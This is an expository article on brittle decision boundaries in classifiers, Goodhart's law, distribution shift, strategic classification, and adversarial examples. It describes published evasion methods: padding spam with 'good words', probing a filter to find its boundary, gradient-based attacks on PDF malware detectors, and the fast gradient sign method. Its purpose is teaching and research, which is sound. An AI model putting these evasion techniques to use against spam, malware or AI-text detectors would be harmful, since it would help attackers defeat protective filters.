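# Brittle decision boundaries and Goodhart's law in deployed classifiers

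## What a decision boundary is and where training data fix it

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of several classes. For example, a spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, and a digit reader sorts pictures of handwritten numerals into ten classes, 0 to 9. Engineers usually build a classifier by collecting examples, each with its correct answer, called a label, and running a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The resulting rule divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and the places where the answer switches form the decision boundary. Researchers call a boundary brittle when a slightly changed input, or an ordinary input of a slightly new kind, falls on the wrong side of it even though no sensible person would change the answer.

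Most classifiers with two classes compute a single number, the score, from the input and assign one class if the score is above a threshold and the other if it is below. The simplest kind is the linear classifier. Its input is a list of numbers x1, x2, …, such as the word counts in an email or the brightness of each pixel in an image, and its score is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. If the threshold is zero, the inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. Dividing the score by the length of the list of weights, √(w1² + w2² + …), gives the distance from the input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, scale their weights to length 1 so that the score equals this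 distance. A neural network computes its score through many layers, and its boundary can bend, but it compares the score with a threshold in the same way.

The learned boundary is the set of inputs at which a trained classifier switches from one class to another. The true boundary is where the intended judgement, such as a careful human's, would switch. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, call these the "estimated" and "oracle" boundaries. Their oracle for digits is the reading that people would agree on for any grey-level image. This is slightly idealised, because some scrawls look like a 4 to half of all readers and like a 9 to the rest, so the true boundary is not sharp there. The vagueness matters little, because the troublesome failures involve inputs on which everybody agrees.

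The true boundary runs through the whole space of possible inputs, including images nobody has drawn, but the training examples occupy only part of that space. Where examples are plentiful, the learned boundary is usually close to the true one. Elsewhere, as Haldar and colleagues put it, the learned boundary is merely an extrapolation.

The standard check on a classifier tests its decision boundary only in regions where data like the training examples lie. Before training, engineers set aside some of their labelled examples, and afterwards they count how many of these held-out examples the classifier gets right. Because the held-out examples come from the same collection as the training examples, the count is a good estimate of performance on more data of that kind. But two boundaries that agree where such data lie get the same score, even if they differ everywhere else.

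### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, so that it is a point in the plane. All the positive training examples lie at (1, 0) and all the negative ones at (−1, 0). The true boundary is the vertical axis, and points to its right belong to the positive class. Each training point is at distance 1 from that line.

Rule A takes the sign of x1, and its boundary is the true one. Rule B takes the sign of x1 + 10·x2. Both rules give a score of 1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (−1, 0), and neither makes an error. Because their scores are the same at these points, no measure of fit that compares scores with labels can distinguish them.

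The two boundaries are very different. Rule B's boundary is the line x1 + 10·x2 = 0, which passes through the origin at less than six degrees from the horizontal. The weight vector (1, 10) has length √(1² + 10²) = √101, so each training point is 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the line. The boundary point nearest to (1, 0) is roughly (0.99, −0.10). Moving slightly farther, to (0.98, −0.12), lowers rule B's score to 0.98 − 1.2 = −0.22 and changes its answer to negative, even though the point is still 0.98 to the right of the true boundary.

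Both rules would still make no errors on a million more examples at the same two positions, or on a held-out test set drawn from them. Replacing the 10 in rule B with any larger weight k also leaves the fit perfect, but the distance from the data to the boundary is 1/√(1 + k²), which shrinks towards zero as k grows. A single example in a new position can rule out boundaries that the million repeated examples cannot. If someone adds a positive example at (1, −0.5), rule B scores it 1 − 5 = −4 and gets it wrong. Of all the rules of the form x1 + k·x2, only those with k below 2 classify it correctly. A second positive example at (1, 0.5) rules out every k of −2 or less. Together, the two new examples keep the boundary at least 1/√5, about 0.45, away from the original data.

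Tanay and Griffin proved the general version for linear classifiers. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, the boundary can tilt along that direction by any angle less than a right angle without changing any data point's class, and it can come as close to the data as one likes. Real data usually vary a little in every direction, but a large tilt can still change the class of very few points. Tanay and Griffin work out a case with normally distributed data whose spread in one direction is a thousandth of the spread in the other. Increasing the tilt from a tenth to nine tenths of a right angle changes the class of 0.2 percent of the points, or about two in a test set of a thousand, which few engineers would notice. Images, with hundreds or thousands of pixels, have far more directions of this kind than this two-dimensional example.

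When the data don't determine the rule, the training procedure does. A procedure that finds the smallest weights compatible with the labels produces rule A, whose weights have length 1, compared with 10.05 for rule B. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the error. In this example every adjustment is a multiple of a training input, and all the training inputs have x2 = 0, so the weight on x2 keeps its starting value. Under the standard training losses, the weight on x1 keeps growing, ever more slowly, and the boundary gradually turns towards the vertical, but training stops before the boundary gets there. Haldar and colleagues reach the same conclusion for small neural networks whose data lie strictly in a flat subspace. If training runs to full convergence, the weights that point out of the subspace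 have no influence, so a weakness in those directions comes from large starting weights and from stopping early. They doubt that this is the main cause of trouble with real data, which seldom lie in an exactly flat subspace.

### When the data change

The training distribution is the pattern of inputs and labels that the training examples came from. Distribution shift is any difference between it and the data the classifier receives in use. Statisticians classify shifts using four quantities: p(x), how often each input x occurs; p(y), how often each class y occurs; p(y|x), the chance that input x has label y; and p(x|y), the mix of inputs within class y. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on estimating how common each class is, defines the three usual kinds of shift.

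Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but the relation of labels to inputs, p(y|x), does not. This happens when a university installs a spam filter trained on office mail. In the plane, users would begin to send points like (1, −0.5). Rule A would still make no errors, but rule B would misclassify all of these points, even though no attacker is involved.

Prior probability shift, also called label shift, is a change in the class frequencies p(y) while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam and deployed where only a tenth is spam. Suppose the filter catches 95 percent of spam and wrongly flags 5 percent of good mail. Then 95 percent of flagged messages are spam in the training mix, but only 68 percent are in the new mix. A message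 whose features made it 90 percent likely to be spam in the training mix is only 50 percent likely to be spam in the new one, so if the filter's score is a probability estimated from the training mix, the best threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Such a shift would not reduce the accuracy of rules A and B, since neither makes errors on either class.

Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean, in which p(y|x) changes while p(x) does not. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, it can arise where classes depend on a frame of reference. The class "unwanted" is surely one of these. If a reader asks for a newsletter in March but no longer wants it in June, no boundary learned in March will classify it correctly in both months.

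The usual definition of concept shift compares an input's label in the training data with its label in use, so it applies only to inputs that occur in both sets of data. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) treats this definition as ill-defined where the two sets do not overlap, and replaces it with a comparison between pairs of inputs, one from training and one from use. The training data contain no label at or near the point (1, −0.5), for example, so an engineer who sees rule B fail there cannot tell from those data whether the meaning of the labels has changed or the boundary was wrong there all along.

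### Inputs that someone chooses

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a classifier err, usually a slightly altered version of one that it classifies correctly. The point (0.98, −0.12) is an adversarial example for rule B. To compare classifiers fairly, researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change that an attacker may make in a test, and they must state which distance measures it. Two common choices are L2, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate, and L-infinity, which is the largest change in any single coordinate.

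The L2 and L-infinity sizes of the same change can differ greatly. Adding 0.1 to the brightness of every pixel in a 28-by-28 picture is a change of 0.1 in L-infinity and 2.8 in L2, while adding it to only one pixel is a change of 0.1 in both. Tanay and Griffin, who make a similar comparison, call the choice of L-infinity reasonable but arbitrary, since the distances in use need not match what people see. For rule B the choice makes little difference. The boundary is 1/√101, or about 0.0995, away in L2 and 1/11, or about 0.0909, away in L-infinity, which is smaller because the attacker may move both coordinates by the full amount at once.

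Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after the strongest known attack within the budget. With an L2 budget of 0.2, robust accuracy is 100 percent for rule A and zero for rule B, though their ordinary accuracy is identical. With a budget of 0.05, their robust accuracies are equal, so the figure means little without the budget and the distance measure.

The word "known" in that definition calls for some caution. Anyone can calculate the worst possible change for a linear rule, but for a neural network the attacker has to search for it. A better search may later lower the same classifier's robust accuracy, so the measured figure is an upper limit. Haldar and colleagues wanted to find the smallest successful change, but this was computationally infeasible, so they raised the strength of the attack until robust accuracy fell to 10 percent and compared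 classifiers by that strength.

A budget can also be too large. With a budget of 1.5, an attacker can move (1, 0) to (−0.5, 0), where the true label is negative. Rule A classifies the new point correctly, but the test counts an error because it still uses the original point's label. The budget therefore has to stay below the distance to the true boundary, and nobody has a formula for that distance for photographs.

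### Goodhart's law and the two proxies

A proxy is something that people measure or optimise in place of their real goal because it has tracked that goal in the cases they have seen. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. The law comes from monetary policy. In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart and colleagues at the Bank of England estimated an equation that tied the amount of money people hold to incomes and interest rates. It looked stable, and the Bank used the work as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending. Broad money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation allowed. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of this to the new regime, under which banks competed for deposits with far more attractive interest rates. Similar equations became unreliable in most developed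 countries at the time, and the worst breakdown was almost always in whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart noted this in a jocular footnote for a conference hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank traces the first reference to the law to the paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". In the classic wording, an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) cheerfully drew the converse, that the money statistic would doubtless become reliable again now that the Chancellor had set a target too ludicrous for anyone to heed.

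*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) builds a model from the footnote. A statistician fits a prediction rule to unmanipulated data and publishes it, and the people it will score then alter their inputs, at some cost, to raise their predictions. If the cost grows with the square of the alteration and is the same for every input, people alter each input in proportion to its weight in the rule, and the total inflation of the prediction is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The model predicts a quantity rather than a class, but the same arithmetic applies in the plane. Under rule B, tampering with x2 inflates the score a hundred times as much as tampering with x1, although x2 gave the statistician no information because it never varied in the training data.

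In any classifier that learns from labelled examples, the labels are a proxy for the intended judgement, and the learned score is a proxy for the labels. Either proxy can fail while the other holds. Suppose that people press the spam button to get rid of newsletters they once signed up for. A filter trained on those labels learns what people click, not what counts as spam, and fitting the labels more closely only makes it better at predicting clicks. Rule B's training labels are all correct, and a careful person would also label (0.98, −0.12) correctly, but the score departs from the correct labels in a region where none had been collected. An attacker who searches for such regions is treating the score as a target, though how well Goodhart's law describes the result is disputed, partly because later writers distinguish four kinds of failure under its name. The two failures need different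 repairs. Careful relabelling would help the spam filter but not rule B, which needs examples in new regions or a different training procedure.

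## Spam and malware filters and the people trying to pass them, from 2004

By 2004, email spam filters were in an arms race with spammers. The early filters worked well, but *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers then began to pad their messages with words typical of ordinary mail and to break up telltale words with stray punctuation. When engineers adjusted the filters to catch those tricks, the spammers found others. Methods for handling distribution shift usually assume that the data changes independently of the classifier, but in this case the shift is a response to the classifier, because a spammer's next message depends on what the filter blocked last time.

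### Pasting in innocent words

The usual spam filter of the time was naive Bayes, a linear classifier that weights each word by the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. A word ten times as common in legitimate mail contributes about −2.3, so adding nine such words gets a message past the filter even if it originally scored 20 above the threshold. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each class, so nine words that a spammer pasted in together count as nine separate pieces of evidence that the message is legitimate. A human reader would still recognize the message as spam, so the learned boundary is far from the true one here.

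Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. In the simplest version, a spammer gained 20 units when a message got through and lost one unit for each word added, so adding up to about 20 words was worthwhile. The test messages came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, a plain filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer altered anything and all 481 afterwards. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates these changes. For each incoming message, it estimates which spam messages a spammer making as few changes as possible would have turned into it, and counts their probabilities as evidence that the message is spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the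 plain filter missed 408 and the anticipating filter missed 164.

This recovery depended on the spammer having planned against the old filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding, they never reached a stable state. Once the filter was retrained, words the spammer had overused no longer counted as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, and a round later they counted as evidence of legitimate mail again.

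In the model, the spammer also had complete knowledge of the filter, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they measured how well a spammer could evade a filter without that knowledge. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on about half a million messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled. Both filters are linear, but maximum entropy training chooses the weights directly to separate the two classes. Both had a false-positive rate of 10 percent, partly because users had mislabelled some messages.

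A spammer who can't see the filter's decisions has to guess which words to add. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them. Words common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked far better. A spammer with a mailbox behind the filter can locate the decision boundary. The spammer starts with a legitimate message, removes its words and adds those of a spam message, one at a time, until the filter blocks the result. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. The spammer then adds each dictionary word in turn to the version that was only just blocked, and keeps the words that get it through. A longer search finds the most effective of these words.

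| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages sent) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages sent) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through. On unaltered mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes, but it was much easier to fool once the spammer could send test messages. A few of its weights were very large. The word it weighted most strongly toward legitimate mail supplied 63 percent of the score change that the median blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13 percent for naive Bayes. Training the filter to use smaller weights raised the number of words needed by 60 to 100 percent, but it was still easier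 to fool than naive Bayes.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found that worked. Looking for lists of unrelated words would not help for long, because a spammer can paste in real paragraphs that contain them. Random errors in the filter's answers would only force the spammer to send more test messages. Before retraining, the weaker of the two test-message attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63 percent for naive Bayes and by more than 99 percent for maximum entropy. After retraining on 5,000 messages, in which the spam had been altered in the same way, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the experiment gave spammers no chance to look for new words, and Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that filters could be retrained faster than spammers could search. People now try to evade other classifiers too. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating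 tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, reports that students have tools that get AI-written text past the detectors schools use.

### Following the score downhill

The most effective way to get any message past a linear filter is to add the words with the most negative weights. When the boundary is curved, the best change depends on the input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, found it by applying gradient descent to the input instead of the weights. The attacker computes the direction in which the score falls fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats.

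Let g(x) be the score, with positive values meaning malicious. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x0 and looks for the x that minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) · Σ k((x − xi)/h),

where the distance from x0 to x may not exceed a limit, dmax. The sum runs over n benign samples x1, …, xn that the attacker has collected. The function k is a bump, highest when x coincides with xi and falling towards zero with distance, and h sets its width. The sum is therefore large where benign samples are dense. The number λ sets how much this density counts, and with λ = 0 the attacker simply lowers the score.

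Only lowering the score can fail because the score at best estimates how likely a given input is to be malicious, not how common such inputs are. Where there are no training examples, the score varies almost arbitrarily. Descending the score may lead into such a region and stop at a local minimum where the score is still positive, so the filter still catches the sample. If attackers work from their own copy of the filter, it may also disagree with the original where neither had data. The density term draws the search back towards real benign samples, where the score is more reliable and tends to be negative.

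Biggio and colleagues altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labeled it a 7. Without the density term, the altered image barely resembled a 7. Adding the term made it look like a mixture of the two digits, though the score fell more slowly. The attack worked without the term because the classifier accepted anything sufficiently unlike a 3. If a classifier's boundary tightly encloses the benign class, an attacker has to imitate that class.

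The main test used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, which the classifiers judged by counting about 100 structural keywords in each file. Removing a keyword can corrupt a file, so the attacker could only add them. At a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, 5 to 10 additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. The attack usually kept adding the same heavily weighted keyword. An attacker who had only 100 samples and trained a substitute classifier on them did almost as well.

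Neural networks seemed much more robust until Biggio and colleagues added the density term. Far from the boundary, the networks' scores were nearly flat, so plain descent had little slope to follow and stopped almost at once. With the density term, many more of the altered files got through. The networks had seemed robust because the search failed, which is a risk whenever robust accuracy is measured by the strongest *known* attack. As a defence, Biggio and colleagues suggested penalising "blind spots", regions with few examples that a classifier treats as legitimate. They expected this to raise the false-positive rate, presumably because some harmless files are unusual too.

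### Applicants who respond to the rule

A spam filter's owner has no reason to care how much of a burden evasion is for spammers, but a school or lender using a classifier to score applicants does have reason to care about the burden on them, because some deserve to pass. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues present this as a consequence of Goodhart's law, and later writers call such deliberate gaming adversarial Goodhart.

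In their model the designer publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x then picks the new features y that maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where c is the cost of the change. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so people change their features only if the change gets them accepted and costs less than 2.

Suppose that each applicant has a number, that applicants at 5 or more are qualified, that passing is worth 2, and that inflating the number costs 1 per unit. If the designer sets the threshold at 5, an applicant at 4 inflates the number by 1 and passes. An applicant at 2 doesn't, because the cost of 3 exceeds the benefit. At exactly 3 the cost equals the benefit, and Hardt and colleagues assume that applicants then leave their number unchanged. So everyone above 3 passes, including the unqualified applicants between 3 and 5.

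The remedy is to move the threshold to 7. Only applicants above 5 now find it worthwhile to climb, and the classifier is right about everyone except a person at precisely 5. But a qualified applicant at 5.5 must now spend 1.5 units of effort to get a result that used to require none. If applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a fifth of them spend an average of 1 unit each under either threshold. The total effort is therefore the same, but it shifts from unqualified people to qualified ones. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) points out the same extra effort in one of its examples.

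The new threshold also depends on the designer estimating the cost accurately. If a unit actually costs 2, applicants can climb only one unit, and the classifier rejects qualified people between 5 and 6. If it costs 0.5, everyone above 3 passes again. A qualified applicant at 6 who doesn't know how to game the classifier also fails. This is a realistic worry because most participants in the user study in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) responded sub-optimally even when told how much each feature counted.

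With many features, the same approach works if each set of features has a cost and moving from one set to another costs the difference. The designer can then set the threshold on that cost, because changes that cost nothing cannot separate one applicant from another. For arbitrary costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting very close to the best classifier is computationally intractable (NP-hard). They tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that adding words costs spammers little and removing a link costs them more, since spam without its link earns less. Their classifier beat a standard linear one once there was even a little gaming, including when the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. However, the gaming was simulated, so the test shows little about how real spammers would respond.

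Hardt and colleagues argue against keeping the rule secret because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that secrecy can also cause errors, because people who cannot see the rule respond to their own estimate of it. If the designer assumes that they respond to the real rule, small differences between the estimate and the rule can produce very large errors. Partial secrecy may work better. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), people know several possible rules but not which one applies. On artificial data, a classifier that ignored gaming reached 62.9 percent accuracy. A fully public classifier that allowed for gaming reached 88.4 percent but placed a heavy burden on people. With three possible rules, accuracy was 99.2 percent and the burden was low. However, the two classes in these data were cleanly separable,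 which is seldom true of real applicants.

### Gaming and improvement

All of this assumes that applicants raise their number without becoming more qualified. Suppose instead that they raise it by studying and learn something real. With the threshold at 5, those between 3 and 5 study until they are qualified, and the classifier is right to accept them. Raising the threshold to 7 to stop cheating would make them give up studying, and nobody new would become qualified.

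Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define gaming as a change that alters the classifier's prediction but not the true label, and improvement as one that alters both. Their example is a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source software. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people more skilled, but if skilled people simply contribute more, extra contributions only make the application look better. Past records may show the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

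Miller and colleagues show that whether a classifier encourages improvement depends on how hard its features are to change, as well as on whether they cause the desired quality. A classifier that relies entirely on a symptom can still encourage improvement if changing the symptom together with a cause is easier than changing the symptom alone. They also prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. Finding the best classifier in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) likewise requires knowing how outcomes respond when people change their features. Designers can rarely observe this without repeated controlled trials, so the paper proposes estimating it from data.

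Retraining is a less certain remedy here than it was for spam. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models institutions and users adapting to each other over a long period, and finds that faster retraining can lead gaming by unqualified users to prevail. In the model, better detection of gaming helped, as did showing users what they could change to be accepted. These results come from simulated populations, but they count against retraining as a general remedy.

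People may also adapt to a rule that doesn't exist. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants in all, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them, because they believe that AI values analytical traits. In one study, participants rated their own approach to tasks on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. If an employer required a score above 6, 27 percent of participants would get the job only under AI assessment. Some of that may be ordinary inconsistency, since participants answered on two occasions at least four days apart.

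The belief need not be true of any real system, and it was easy to change. In another of the studies, with places in a research pool at stake, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write a reason an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition. Those participants then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human assessor.

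## Small changes that fool image classifiers, 2013 to 2016

The changes Biggio and colleagues made to turn a handwritten 3 into a 7 were easy to see. The same year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that some of the best image classifiers of the time misclassified images after changes too small to see. One was AlexNet, the neural network that had won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, and AlexNet then labelled them all "ostrich". Over 64 images, the average change was 0.0065 per pixel (as a root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

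They found these images by optimisation. Given an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the smallest change r, measured in L2, that made the network assign x + r to class l while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they minimised

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

instead. The loss is low when the network favours class l, and c sets how heavily a larger change counts against the attacker. They repeated the search with different values of c to find a small change that worked. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network.

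Random changes did far less damage than chosen ones. On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, two small networks with test errors of about 1.6 percent misclassified every training image after changes chosen to fool them, which averaged about 0.06 per pixel. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise about sixteen times as large, the digits were hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

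### Transfer between networks and the idea of pockets

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, which researchers call transfer. To measure it, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained networks A and B, which differed in size, on the first half, and network C, built like A, on the second. When they altered the test images just enough for A to misclassify all of them, B misclassified 26 percent and C 6 percent, compared with about 2 percent of unaltered images. Enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rates to 98 percent for B and 43 percent for C. Random noise of that size left both below 3 percent. An attacker can therefore practise on a substitute network, even one trained on different images, as Biggio and colleagues had done with PDF files.

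Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product, leaving aside the normalisation steps between layers, is almost 800,000. Real changes may grow less, but a limit this large does not guarantee that small changes have small effects.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) tentatively proposed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of input space. These pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never contains a point from one, but so densely scattered that nearly every image has one close by. The paper compared them to the rational numbers, which have zero probability of being picked at random from the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every real number.

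Tanay and Griffin turned the comparison into a classifier. It labels positive numbers "plus" and negative numbers "minus", but gives every rational number the opposite label. The rule makes no errors on randomly picked numbers, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. They objected that the analogy gives no reason why training should produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues said they did not deeply understand how often such errors occur. Transfer is also hard to explain this way, because networks A and C would need pockets of errors in many of the same places even though they shared no training images.

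### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were too linear, where the earlier explanation had blamed their extreme non-linearity. Take a linear score w·x and let the attacker change each input by at most ε, which is an L-infinity budget. The new score is w·x + w·η, where η is the list of changes. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. In symbols, η = ε·sign(w). The score then rises by

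ε·(|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|) = ε·m·n,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. To lower the score, the attacker reverses all the signs.

The budget ε doesn't depend on the number of inputs n, but the sum grows with n. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 0.007, which is less than two brightness steps. The score moves by 0.05 for an MNIST image with 784 pixels, and by 10.5 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs. If the signs of the changes were random, their effects would mostly cancel. When all the weights have the same size, the typical effect of a random change is smaller by a factor of √n, or about 390 for the photograph. This is why noise does much less harm than a chosen change of the same size.

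Neural networks are not linear, but engineers build many of them from pieces that are, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that an attack designed for a linear score would therefore work on them too. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, replaces x with

x + ε·sign(∇x J),

where J is the network's training loss on the correct label and ∇x J lists how fast the loss rises as each input increases. A single gradient calculation, of the kind used in training, gives the whole change, whereas the 2013 search needed many. For a linear classifier with two classes this is the most damaging change possible within the budget. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, such a classifier went from 1.6 percent errors to 99 percent with ε = 0.25.

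The table gives their results for other classifiers. Softmax regression is a linear classifier for several classes, maxout is a type of neural network, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to its answer.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
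| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 is easy to see, and is about four times the average that the 2013 search needed for its MNIST networks. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. On ImageNet, where much smaller changes suffice, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an error rate of around 63 to 69 percent for ε between 2 and 32 brightness steps. That is an oddly small increase in errors for a change sixteen times as large. If the network were linear, its score would move sixteen times as far, so the linear approximation presumably breaks down well before 32 steps.

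The linear account offers an explanation for transfer. If the direction of the change matters more than the exact point it reaches, any direction that broadly agrees with the gradient will work, and networks that learn similar weights will share many such directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a maxout network's adversarial examples to two simpler classifiers. When both the maxout network and softmax regression were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 percent of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near particular points in input space, the figure was 54.3 percent. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer, but not the only one.

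"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also ruled out the idea that these errors come from the quirks of individual networks and would disappear if many networks were averaged. Twelve maxout networks together still misclassified 91.1 percent of the altered images when the attack targeted the whole group, and 87.9 percent when it targeted only one member.

### Confident answers to meaningless images

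All these attacks start from a real image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random patterns and searched for images that a network would classify with high confidence. Their evolutionary algorithm stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class, randomly changes one of them, and keeps the result for any class where it scores higher than the current best. The search maximizes the class score, which for real photographs had usually been high only when the object was there.

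For an MNIST network with an error rate of 0.94 percent, every run took at most 50 generations to produce images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99 percent confidence. The images looked like television static. To test whether the small training set was the cause, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of AlexNet. Changing pixels independently worked much less well on this network. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.6 percent, although for 45 classes the search found static that the network assigned to the class with at least 99 percent confidence.

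A second method evolved small programs that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the network's median confidence in the resulting images reached 88.1 percent, similar to its confidence on natural photographs. People could rarely guess the class, but once told it they could often see the connection. The "baseball", for instance, had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped the method would produce recognisable pictures, and it was capable of doing so, since visitors to a website had bred some with the same kind of program. But the network had learned features that distinguish a baseball from the other 999 classes, and an image with those features received a high score for that class even without the rest of the ball.

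Nguyen and colleagues then added the fooling images to the training set as an extra class. On MNIST they repeated this for 15 rounds, and evolution still produced new images that the network classified with 99.99 percent confidence. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the website into the new class. It had learned to detect the style of these images, which is much easier than detecting that an image is meaningless.

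Their explanation was that the region a classifier assigns to a class can be far larger than the part real examples occupy, so an image deep inside the region can score very high even though it is far from all the data. Goodfellow and colleagues added that a linear score becomes more extreme the farther an input is from the boundary, so evolutionary search was hardly necessary to find such images. They fed random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it assigned 98 percent of the samples to some digit with more than 50 percent probability. Much of this noise lay outside the range of valid pixel values. Softmax regression made the same error on 60 percent of the samples and the RBF network on none.

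Robust accuracy doesn't measure errors like these, because it only tests small changes to real inputs. Newer networks still make them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90 percent confident of a chosen class. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 by the same measure. The result was similar for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Images that CLIP matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise and varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The same was true of images that it matched to a string of random letters.

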